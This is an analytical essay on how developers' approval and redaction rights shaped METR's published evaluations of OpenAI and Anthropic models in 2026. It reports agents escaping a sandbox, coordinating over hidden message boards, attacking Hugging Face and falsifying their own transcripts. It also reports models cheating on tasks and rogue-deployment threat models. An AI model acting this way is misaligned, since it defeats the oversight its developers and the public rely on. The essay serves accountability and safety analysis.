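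METR's account of what happened is much more favourable. It had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the text for confidential information and intellectual property, but would not judge conclusions about safety. METR said that the review didn't change its conclusions, takeaways or tone, or lead to any other changes it considered problematic. The review may have led to changes that METR thought harmless, but METR didn't list any.

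After the earlier GPT-5 evaluation, by contrast, Lucas Sato of METR answered a reader's question by listing what METR had redacted: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He added that none of this affected the conclusions. A short list helps readers judge whether the omissions seem harmless, and METR could publish one with every report if the developer agreed.

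As with GPT-5, OpenAI had to approve METR's note about the review. If readers trust METR to be honest, its specific assurance is still good evidence that OpenAI didn't force it to soften its conclusions. A developer with approval rights can remove a sentence but can't make an evaluator write a false one. If OpenAI had forced such changes, METR could have left out the assurance or refused to publish.

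However, the assurance covers only changes made after the review. An evaluator that knows a developer's lawyers will read its draft may choose milder words from the start. METR may not have done this, and the summary is fairly direct about the cheating, but an evaluator might find it hard to tell whether it had softened its own wording.

The footnote also can't show what OpenAI would do if METR reached a conclusion that could stop a release. METR's published reports on GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Sol all needed OpenAI's approval, and in all three METR judged the risks it examined to be low or below the critical level. METR's account of the cheating was embarrassing, but OpenAI had little to gain by blocking it because the company was disclosing similar behaviour itself. According to Transformer, OpenAI's system card reported that in about one of every 400 tasks in simulations based on its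 employees' coding work, Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to.

If METR had instead concluded from private evidence that Sol could automate AI research, OpenAI might well have let it publish that conclusion, but the public would have had no guarantee of hearing about it. The absence of a warning therefore proves very little, even if a published report is fully trustworthy. METR accepted this, writing that nobody should treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

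METR nevertheless called the evaluation an excellent step forward, and thought it useful to try out such evaluations without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. A broad clause also has some justification, because a conclusion can itself reveal a secret, such as when a model is dangerous because of a new training method, and lawyers can't predict every such case.

But if OpenAI intended to check only for confidential information, it would have lost little by putting that limit in the contract. An informal understanding depends on the people who reached it, and they may leave or come under pressure when a finding threatens a release. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that other terms are possible. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings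 depended significantly on what was missing.

### The full report that did not appear

METR doesn't seem to have published a full report on Sol. In late November 2026, the list of evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* had 15 entries, 12 of them marked as partnerships with developers. The only entry for Sol was the June summary, and METR's list of updates showed no later report on the model.

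The approval requirement can't be the whole explanation, because METR published detailed reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under the same condition. METR may have seen little point in documenting a measurement it didn't trust, or it may have had more urgent work. A fuller account might have needed private information that OpenAI didn't want to release. METR gave no sign in the summary that OpenAI had blocked anything, and it didn't say whether it would publish more.

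### Different terms for Claude Opus 5.5

Three months later, METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an agreement that gave the developer more direct influence over the wording. METR (2026) drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Anthropic printed the text in its system card, and METR posted it on its website. The agreement was unpaid.

The main risk for readers here is that the developer softens the report, rather than that no report appears. METR's sign-off protects against statements METR considers false, but less well against changes of emphasis, because an evaluator may accept a sentence it would never have written.

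METR had access to Opus 5.5 for 10 business days, half the time an independent evaluation often needs, according to the AI Evaluator Forum's standard. It tested the model on five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It called the work preliminary, and didn't try to assess the model's alignment or verify that Anthropic was complying with any particular threshold in its own policies.

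Those limits matter because many people read only the start of a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says in its executive summary that the company determined the model remained far from substituting for its researchers, and that internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. It adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". That may be accurate, but a reader who stops there could easily think that outsiders had verified Anthropic's determination, and METR had said it was not trying to do that.

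## The Frontier Risk Report: one evaluator, four developers and no approval right

METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) on 19 May, five weeks before its summary on Sol. The report covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, none of which had the right to approve it. METR wanted to know whether the AI agents these companies use internally could escape human control.

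METR had set out the plan six months earlier, in its autumn *Progress Report* (2025). It would assess each company as a whole rather than one model at a time, then combine the results into a single public judgement of the industry. This approach doesn't depend on release dates, so it can cover models the public has never used. But it also needed unusual publication terms, because under the contract clauses OpenAI had released, a tester's results on an unreleased model stay confidential.

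### What the companies gave

The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information, partly through a questionnaire, about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly the technology was improving.

METR also gathered its own evidence. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), it used six benchmarks, four of which it had built, and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. In March, one METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing part of its system for monitoring agents. A member of Anthropic's staff had initiated this separate project, and METR included the findings in the report.

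METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they couldn't have kept a large one going against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the coming months.

METR told its supporters that this access had let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. However, the limit applied to agents in use in February and March, and the report came out nine weeks after the assessment ended. The limit was already becoming outdated by then, according to METR's own forecast.

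### Who could remove what

METR first wrote a private report for each company. In a hypothetical case, a company has told METR that its agents deleted logs of their mistakes 30 times in a month. After seeing this figure in its private report, the company can let METR publish it, remove it, or have METR attribute it to an unnamed company.

METR then wrote the public report from the facts the companies had released and public material. It sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date to notify them, not to ask for approval. Some commented, and METR made minor edits to correct details or add information. In a thread copied in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR said that the companies "had no editorial control".

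| Material | Who could keep it out of the report |
|---|---|
| System cards, other publications and tests of public models | METR only |
| Companies' answers and their private accounts of incidents | The company concerned |
| Results of METR's tests on internal models | Presumably the company concerned, where the results were not public |
| Conclusions, wording and emphasis | METR only |

Unlike OpenAI in the Sol evaluation, a company in the pilot could not block a conclusion on the grounds that it depended on private evidence. The invented company could remove its 30 deletions from the report, but METR could still write that agents conceal their mistakes, so readers would get the same conclusion with less evidence.

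Facts and conclusions are not always easy to separate. For example, the fact that a company keeps no record of what its agents do is non-public, but it may also be the most important finding about that company. A developer that can remove any such fact has much of the power that an approval right would give it. The pilot let companies redact or anonymise anything non-public that concerned them, without the narrow limits on redaction that Charnock and colleagues recommend.

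A company could also withdraw for any reason until it had approved the release of its information, and METR would not announce the withdrawal. It could therefore read its private report, dislike it and drop out. This would have amounted to a veto over the whole publication if the study had covered only one developer, but with four, METR could still have published a report on the remaining three.

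The report names four participants, but more companies may have started. METR also lists Amazon among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments. Amazon may well have taken part in a different pilot, and there is no evidence that it left this one. But if a company had withdrawn quietly, there would be no evidence of it, so these four may be a favourable selection of the companies METR approached.

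### What pooling protects and what it hides

Covering several developers in one report probably makes it easier for each to agree to take part. A developer that agrees to a report about itself alone risks bad publicity that its rivals avoid, whereas developers in a joint report share the attention. Meta's participation is mild evidence for this, because Llama 4 had no known outside tests, but Meta may have had other reasons to join. The other four developers in the Future of Life Institute's survey, xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not in the report.

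A joint report can also let an evaluator publish a conclusion that would otherwise reveal confidential information. For example, METR could write that not every company can detect a certain kind of misbehaviour, without identifying those that can't.

When findings are pooled, readers may not learn which company has the problem. Pooling hides nothing when a finding holds for all four. For example, METR relied on statements that none of the companies had intentionally trained its models' reasoning to look legible. Someone interested only in Google learns as much from this as from a report on Google alone. But if an evaluator writes that one company in four keeps no logs, and readers have no other clue, they can only put the chance at 25% for each. The three companies that keep logs then come under undeserved suspicion, while the fourth receives less blame than it should.

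This affects METR's main conclusion, that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have kept a large one going. The claim about large deployments is true only if it holds for every company. The claim about small ones might apply equally to all four or mainly to one or two, and the executive summary doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. Readers can therefore apply the reassurance about large deployments to each company with more confidence than the warning about small ones.

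Each company received its own private report, so it could fix its weaknesses. Pooling mainly affects outsiders, such as customers, investors and regulators, who might press a company that fails to fix them. They can't favour the safest of the four companies if they don't know which it is.

METR named companies in some places. The report documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent*. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) describes two of the report's cases and names the developer in each. In one, an internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use certain software and inserted code to erase the evidence. In the other, an Anthropic agent exploited a loophole even though its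 user had told it not to cheat. An appendix to the report also includes a section of information that Anthropic shared.

The report names the companies but makes them hard to rank. METR said it had tried not to invite obvious comparisons of their capabilities or safety. It charted the incidents by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how much it had done to avoid detection, rather than by developer.

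There is a good argument for this restraint. METR drew the incidents from system cards, companies' private disclosures and its own tests. A company that monitors its agents closely and reports what it sees will add more incidents to the list than one that hardly monitors them. Ranking companies by the number of incidents would penalise the most open one, which might share less next time.

Evaluators may leave names out even when they don't need developers' cooperation. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits for Congress, tested the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. The tests were covert, so they did not depend on the developers' goodwill. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators got past the safeguards on all four, but that the GAO did not identify the platforms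 in its detailed findings. The GAO accepted Anthropic's point that it had run too few trials to compare the platforms. Readers still learned something about each company, because the main finding applied to all four.

Small samples and uneven evidence are reasons not to publish a ranking of companies, but they are much weaker reasons not to name a company that lacks a particular safeguard, since that requires no comparison. METR could have named such a company only if the company had released the information.

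### Omissions without a mark

METR stated at the top of the report that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where noted. It indicated a redaction in the text only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a decision it called "a subjective judgment call".

Readers therefore don't know how many passages the companies removed, from which parts of the report or at whose request. METR did say that the missing material included a number of interesting details supporting its key claims. Leaving them out probably makes the report look less well supported, and perhaps less worrying, than it would with them included. Companies have little reason to remove details that make them look good, unless those details are also trade secrets.

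METR's general statement is still useful because it covers all four companies, and METR would damage its reputation if someone later showed that a crucial fact was missing. But readers have to trust METR's view of what mattered. A detail that seems minor in an assessment of rogue deployments could be important to someone studying fraud, or to a customer deciding whether to use a company's agents.

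Marking every removal would have left gaps beside companies' names, which would suggest that those companies had something to hide, and the position of a gap might reveal what. A total with a rough description of the removed material, like Lucas Sato's list for the GPT-5 report, would have revealed very little.

METR said that its need for good relationships with companies had influenced both the silent exit and its "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Most careful authors would do the same, but METR didn't say how it had treated the harder cases, where a claim was defensible but of doubtful relevance.

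A reader commented on the Substack version of METR's report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That is a fair description of a voluntary exercise, but METR disclosed these pressures itself, in a report the companies couldn't block, and said it stood by its conclusions despite them.

### One organisation's judgement

METR chose the questions, ran the tests, wrote the private reports, decided which redactions mattered and drew the conclusions. As the only evaluator, it could apply the same standard to all four companies, and it was better placed to notice an implausible set of answers because it had seen all four. Four evaluators with one company each would probably have used different methods, making their results difficult to combine.

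A mistake in METR's reasoning could affect its verdict on every company. Outsiders can check METR's use of system cards and other public sources, but not whether it read the private evidence correctly or whether the redactions were as unimportant as it thought. The companies could correct errors about themselves, but they had less reason to object if METR had been too generous, and each presumably saw only its own confidential material.

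A second evaluator with access to the same files could have tested METR's judgement without publishing any more secrets. But it would have needed all four companies' consent, and their secrets could have leaked from it too. METR already carries that risk, even with its confidentiality rules, because a joint report requires someone to bring four rivals' information together. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes that they reached no sensitive information.

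Few other organisations could easily repeat the exercise. METR had estimated that it could make good use of around $5 million for risk assessment work in 2026, and it already had working relationships with the companies. It tentatively planned a second round for late 2026, but its list of updates included no new edition as of early November. METR wants future assessments, whoever conducts them, to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

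The pilot's terms did not apply to all of METR's other work. In October 2026 METR reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, and Anthropic again had the right to veto publication of the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions and that METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review. METR had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and METR expected different terms in future.

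## The Hugging Face incident: an investigation edited and redacted with OpenAI

Seven weeks after METR published its Frontier Risk Report, AI agents at OpenAI escaped the company's control. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and meant to keep them isolated from the internet and each other, but they got online and found a way to exchange messages. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They broke into servers and obtained some private data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

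OpenAI then let three outsiders study how the agents had behaved: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy. Their 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on 26 August, the same day OpenAI released its own 37-page technical report. The technology newsletter Platformer pointed out that nothing had required OpenAI to disclose this much.

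### What the investigators could ask

On 29 July the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned about it, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym contributed to the misbehaviour.

OpenAI asked for the question about ExploitGym. The question was sensible because an estimated 30–40% of the benchmark's target programs can't be hacked in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. It was also the question most likely to shift some of the blame from the model to the benchmark.

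The other six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such investigations a day earlier. But METR's proposal also covered whether an incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to be able to search the training data for similar incidents. The agreement with OpenAI covered none of this, and it also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of the company's own investigation.

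OpenAI also chose the period studied, 26 June to 13 July. The end date suits a study of the attack on Hugging Face, since the last meaningful attack took place that day. But agents had been using improvised message boards since May, and between 13 and 19 July they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An internal team had noticed some of the messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July had not understood the messages' significance.

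The public knows about this part of the story, which reflects worst on OpenAI's management, because OpenAI disclosed it. The security firm CrowdStrike, which OpenAI had engaged as an adviser, helped validate the company's findings. METR and Redwood did not check them, so readers have to rely on OpenAI more here than for the rest of the story.

### Two days that became six

The original plan was for two days on OpenAI's premises. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. They asked for more and received about 200, along with 1.2 million entries from the message board, which arrived late on the last day. In the draft they submitted on 1 August, they said they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

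OpenAI invited the investigators back. Before the second visit, they sent the company a list of the data they would need in order to be sure they had seen everything relevant, but offered to go ahead without it as long as they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted because gathering the data would have taken substantial extra time.

During that visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators tested how much of the activity was missing from their transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Of the 15 messages about the attack, they could match only three to agents in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the investigators had roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

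OpenAI then provided a much fuller set of transcripts for a third visit on 15 and 16 August, bringing the total to about 1,300. In a new random sample of 100 messages, the investigators could trace 93 to the exact action that produced them. They estimated that they now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

On the third visit, the investigators learned from the extra data that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts, though the cases they found were only small tests. They also discovered that they had mistaken an agent's name for a phase of a project. A report published after two days would have used less than a third of the evidence and missed at least one important finding.

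Even with limited access, the investigators could use a random sample to find out how incomplete the transcripts were, although only OpenAI could supply the rest. Their right to describe the limits of their work may have given OpenAI a reason to do so, because a company that wants credit for openness has little to gain from a report saying that most of the evidence was missing.

The investigators still could not query the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents, so they couldn't test whether it would also misbehave when given an easier task or different instructions. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That was a reasonable precaution after the model had broken into another company, but it also protected any trade secrets that access to the model might have revealed.

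The transcripts were also far too long for people to read in full. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Even if each had only one million, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for one transcript and more than 30 working years for all 1,300. The investigators therefore relied on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave them about $400,000 in computing credits for this and no other payment. Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

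### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI had agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work in general, but OpenAI could redact any other information that wasn't already public.

Formally, this gave OpenAI less power than its right to approve METR's summary on Sol. But almost everything the investigators knew came from OpenAI's private records and staff, so OpenAI could have cut the report to little more than a statement that a review had taken place.

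OpenAI used this right much more sparingly. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets. OpenAI also removed part of one agent's name, some figures on the length of the transcripts, part of a method for estimating missing activity, and some context about how the main model was trained and used. It cited intellectual property each time.

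Readers probably lose little from most of these cuts. The limit on quotations matters somewhat more, because an agent's exact words are evidence of whether it knew it was doing something wrong, and a paraphrase adds the investigators' interpretation. The most serious loss is likely the context about training, because other developers could have used it to judge whether their own models might behave the same way.

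Readers can see where many of the gaps are. The Frontier Risk Report showed them this only where METR considered the missing material highly relevant. The investigators and OpenAI tried to agree on wording to describe each redaction. At the top of the report, the investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They would have used that statement to warn readers if OpenAI had insisted on an important cut and the two sides had failed to agree on how to describe it.

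Charnock and colleagues consider the report a useful precedent for detailed disclosure, but note that OpenAI had a broad right to redact it. They argue that longer reports matter less than a guarantee that developers can't block an evaluator's findings.

### Changes to structure, emphasis and tone

OpenAI gave feedback on successive drafts on 2, 12, 20 and 24 August. Some of the feedback was about more than confidential information, and the investigators disclosed that they had changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response.

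Two months earlier, METR had said that OpenAI's review had not changed the tone of the Sol summary. That statement is easier to believe now that METR has admitted to such changes in this report. But Wijk and colleagues didn't say which passages changed or how, so readers can't judge whether the edits made the report fairer or just milder.

The investigators found, for example, that many agents wanted to falsify their own records, and that the agents' stated aim was to fool an automated scoring program rather than people. A report that opened with the first finding would sound more alarming than one that opened with the second. There is no evidence that OpenAI asked for the findings to be reordered in this way, and some of its comments surely corrected real mistakes, since its staff knew the systems far better than the three outside investigators did.

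OpenAI could read the investigators' work from the start of August, and it acknowledged in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that their assessment had informed its own analysis. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not correct or respond to it.

The two accounts still differ in places. OpenAI described agents looking for solutions online as a main cause of the incident. The investigators concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI also discussed the agents' worries about scoring, so this difference is one of emphasis, but it suggests that OpenAI did not use its feedback to make the investigators repeat its version.

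The outside report also described the prompt OpenAI had given the agents. OpenAI's own report left it out, as Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, and readers might have suspected that the prompt told the agents to succeed at any cost. The investigators reported that it clearly limited each agent to one intended method and warned that the agent would fail if it used another. This finding helps OpenAI, and it is more convincing because it comes from outsiders.

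### Writing with the next invitation in mind

In a footnote, the investigators disclosed a pressure that would not appear in any contract. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and wrote that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. As METR had in the Frontier Risk Report, they also cited METR's need for good relationships with companies and stood by their conclusions.

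This matters for more than METR's own access. If OpenAI gets worse press for inviting investigators than a rival gets for keeping quiet, other companies will learn to keep quiet, and the public will find out less about the next incident.

A hypothetical evaluator expects five further serious incidents over the next few years. It thinks a blunt report on the current one would lower its chance of being invited to investigate each of them from 60% to 40%. On average, it would then do one fewer investigation (5 × 20%). Softening a few sentences to avoid that loss seems worthwhile.

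The same calculation applies after every later incident. Evaluators always have another invitation to protect, so every report may come out a little softer than it should. The pressure is also likely to be greatest when the findings are worst, because those findings would most deter developers from inviting evaluators again.

Readers of the Hugging Face report know the likely direction of the bias but not its size. The investigators may have removed an adjective or two, or they may have accepted a redaction they could have successfully contested. They could have helped readers judge the size by naming the kinds of decisions affected, without revealing anything confidential.

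Other remedies are partial. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators between reviews, or having colleagues who don't work inside the developer check the findings. This could stop evaluators from growing too close to the developer's staff, but it would do less about the desire for future access, which everyone at the evaluating organisation has reason to share. A law that gave investigators access after a serious incident would address the problem more directly, because they would no longer need the developer's invitation.

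The investigators could still express alarm under their own names. In the week of publication, Cotra (2026) called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, making clear that these were her personal opinions. OpenAI had also used the phrase "warning shot", so this was unlikely to offend the company. A personal post also cannot replace a report when the evidence behind an opinion is confidential.

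### Was the investigation independent?

OpenAI called the investigation independent, and the investigators used the word in their title. Critics objected that OpenAI had set the dates, agreed the questions, supplied the evidence, paid for the computing and kept the right to redact. It could also have ended the arrangement at any time or declined to invite anyone again. These critics argued that OpenAI got the publicity of an outside investigation without the scrutiny that should come with it. Some compared it unfavourably with the US National Transportation Safety Board, which doesn't need an airline's permission to investigate a crash.

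Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, made a similar point about evaluators in general. She told Reuters in October 2026 that they know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

The investigators respond mainly by pointing to how OpenAI behaved. OpenAI invited them back twice, answered their questions during a very busy period and shared more than 1,000 transcripts that it said were unredacted. They thought it valuable to bring in outsiders while a company is still working out what happened, and they called the exercise an excellent precedent.

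Both sides are partly right. The investigators chose how to analyse the data, tested whether it was complete and reached an explanation of the attack that differed in emphasis from OpenAI's. But they had much less freedom over what to investigate and what to publish, so they were only partly independent by Adan and colleagues' definition.

This affects some parts of the report more than others. The account of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July is well supported, and the investigators would have seriously risked their reputations by misrepresenting it. Readers should be more cautious about the tone, and should conclude almost nothing from the report's silence on OpenAI's safeguards or training, because the investigators had agreed not to assess either.

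The exercise is also only partly a precedent worth following. OpenAI behaved well, but another developer could remove nearly everything under the same terms.

### The monitoring review: the same evaluators with less to publish

METR and Redwood were carrying out another review at OpenAI during the same weeks. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents internally. The results became public on 22 October, on much more restrictive terms, The Straits Times reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

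| | Hugging Face investigation | Monitoring review |
|---|---|---|
| Outside researchers | Three | Two |
| What OpenAI received | Drafts, including a private report with over 100 verbatim passages of reasoning | A 61-page report |
| What the public received | A 91-page report with 30 such passages | A broad summary |
| What OpenAI could redact | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Sensitive information |
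| Whether evaluators could disclose redactions | Yes, in wording they worked out with OpenAI | Not independently |
| Time from last day of work to publication | 10 days | About 10 weeks |

The difference in subject probably explains much of the gap. Differences in trust or reputation can't easily explain it, because the same evaluators worked with the same developer at almost the same time. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, and the public wanted to know what had happened. Nobody outside was waiting for an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring system, and a detailed account of it could help someone evade it. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, the evaluators said they had not designed the pilot to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public.

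These are good reasons to publish a summary and redact parts of it, but much weaker reasons to stop evaluators from disclosing that they made redactions, since a count of the redactions would reveal very little. Without that disclosure, readers can't tell whether a topic is missing because the evaluators never examined it, because they found nothing wrong, or because OpenAI removed it.

The evaluators could at least disclose the restriction, so readers know that an unmarked summary may be incomplete. They also said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent. The usual terms that OpenAI described to Reuters earlier in October were already more generous than the pilot's. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The agreements that OpenAI signed with four evaluators on 16 November may give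 that practice a firmer basis, since Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo Research saying it can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

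## The pace of research at Anthropic: what redaction does to a measurement

Anthropic had already accepted similar terms for a study of its own research. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up AI development at the company, and on 5 November it published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them, and most of the evidence on whether this is happening is held by AI developers. METR could publish its general conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

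### Eleven weeks of internal data

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether a shortage of inputs such as data or computing power would soon slow progress. According to METR's summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and algorithmic efficiency, counts of code written, spending on AI agents, internal surveys, and records of which staff had produced which advances.

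METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. It had agreed the scope beforehand, and the most sensitive topics were off limits. In a few other cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information it considered too sensitive. Two Anthropic researchers, who METR believed knew the most about measuring the acceleration, collected data, analysed it and commented on METR's work. Their help probably prevented many mistakes, but it also meant METR relied on Anthropic for some of the analysis as well as the data.

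### About twice as fast

The main public evidence is an index called AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025:

speed-up = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before

METR put this ratio at 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With invented numbers, a ratio of 1.9 would mean that the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19. If the early years were unusually slow and 12 points would be a fairer baseline, the ratio falls to about 1.6. METR acknowledged that its estimate might be too high for this reason, and because the index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check. The estimate might also be too low, since some growth rates had recently risen further.

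Based on all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. That range is wider than the interval for the index, presumably because it also reflects doubts about what the index measures.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On the simplest reading, Anthropic was working at twice its old pace with AI's contribution, and would have been working at about 1.2 times its old pace without it. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this because its view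 of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more information arrived.

Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated in informal Slack polls that the company's best internal model made them around 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't translate directly into faster progress for the company. METR also had reason to be wary because programmers in its 2025 trial had misjudged how AI tools affected their speed.

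Most of the METR researchers on the project accepted the doubling, but METR reported considerable uncertainty and disagreement within the team about how to interpret the evidence.

An earlier disagreement at METR had been easier for outsiders to follow. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output at Anthropic. Kwa disclosed that others at METR disagreed, and that Claude had checked the maths but no other person had. Anthropic also warned in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

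Any reader can repeat Kwa's calculation, or reject its assumption that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. The later disagreement is harder to judge this way because most of the important evidence is missing.

### What Anthropic removed

METR's full report was about 100 pages long. Anthropic's redactions included METR's analysis of the bottlenecks and its detailed description of the data, according to Mowshowitz. The redactions also limited METR's ability to give more detailed estimates of the acceleration, Scripps News reported.

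METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said the table or explanations elsewhere in the text covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. But some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

Readers can compare Anthropic's public models with earlier ones themselves, but the evidence for acceleration is weaker when only public models are counted. Mowshowitz points out that someone could then argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. METR's data also included three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 in its Haiku 5.5 system card, and Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Outsiders cannot test the unreleased models,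 so readers have to trust the scores.

A conclusion is also hard to judge when only some of the evidence for it is public. In a hypothetical case, an evaluator has four estimates of a speed-up, 1.4, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.6, and settles on their average of 2.0. The developer removes the two highest because they would reveal the most about its methods. Readers see 1.4 and 1.8 next to a conclusion of 2.0 and may think the evaluator is exaggerating. If the developer had removed the two lowest instead, the same conclusion would look cautious.

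Mowshowitz thinks METR was implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. This is plausible, since the secrets most worth protecting are probably those behind the fastest progress. But METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. METR conceded that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal for questions this important.

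### Anthropic's response

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, responded the same day in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but it was hard to say exactly how much. He also said that METR had been completely free to form its own conclusions, and that the work was separate from METR's standing access to the company.

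McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

The roadmap argument is strong for research methods but weaker for results, because a rival learns much less from how much some part of the work has sped up than from how Anthropic sped it up. The commercial argument is harder to judge. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome evidence of rapid progress that would alarm regulators, so it isn't obvious which findings the company would have preferred to hide.

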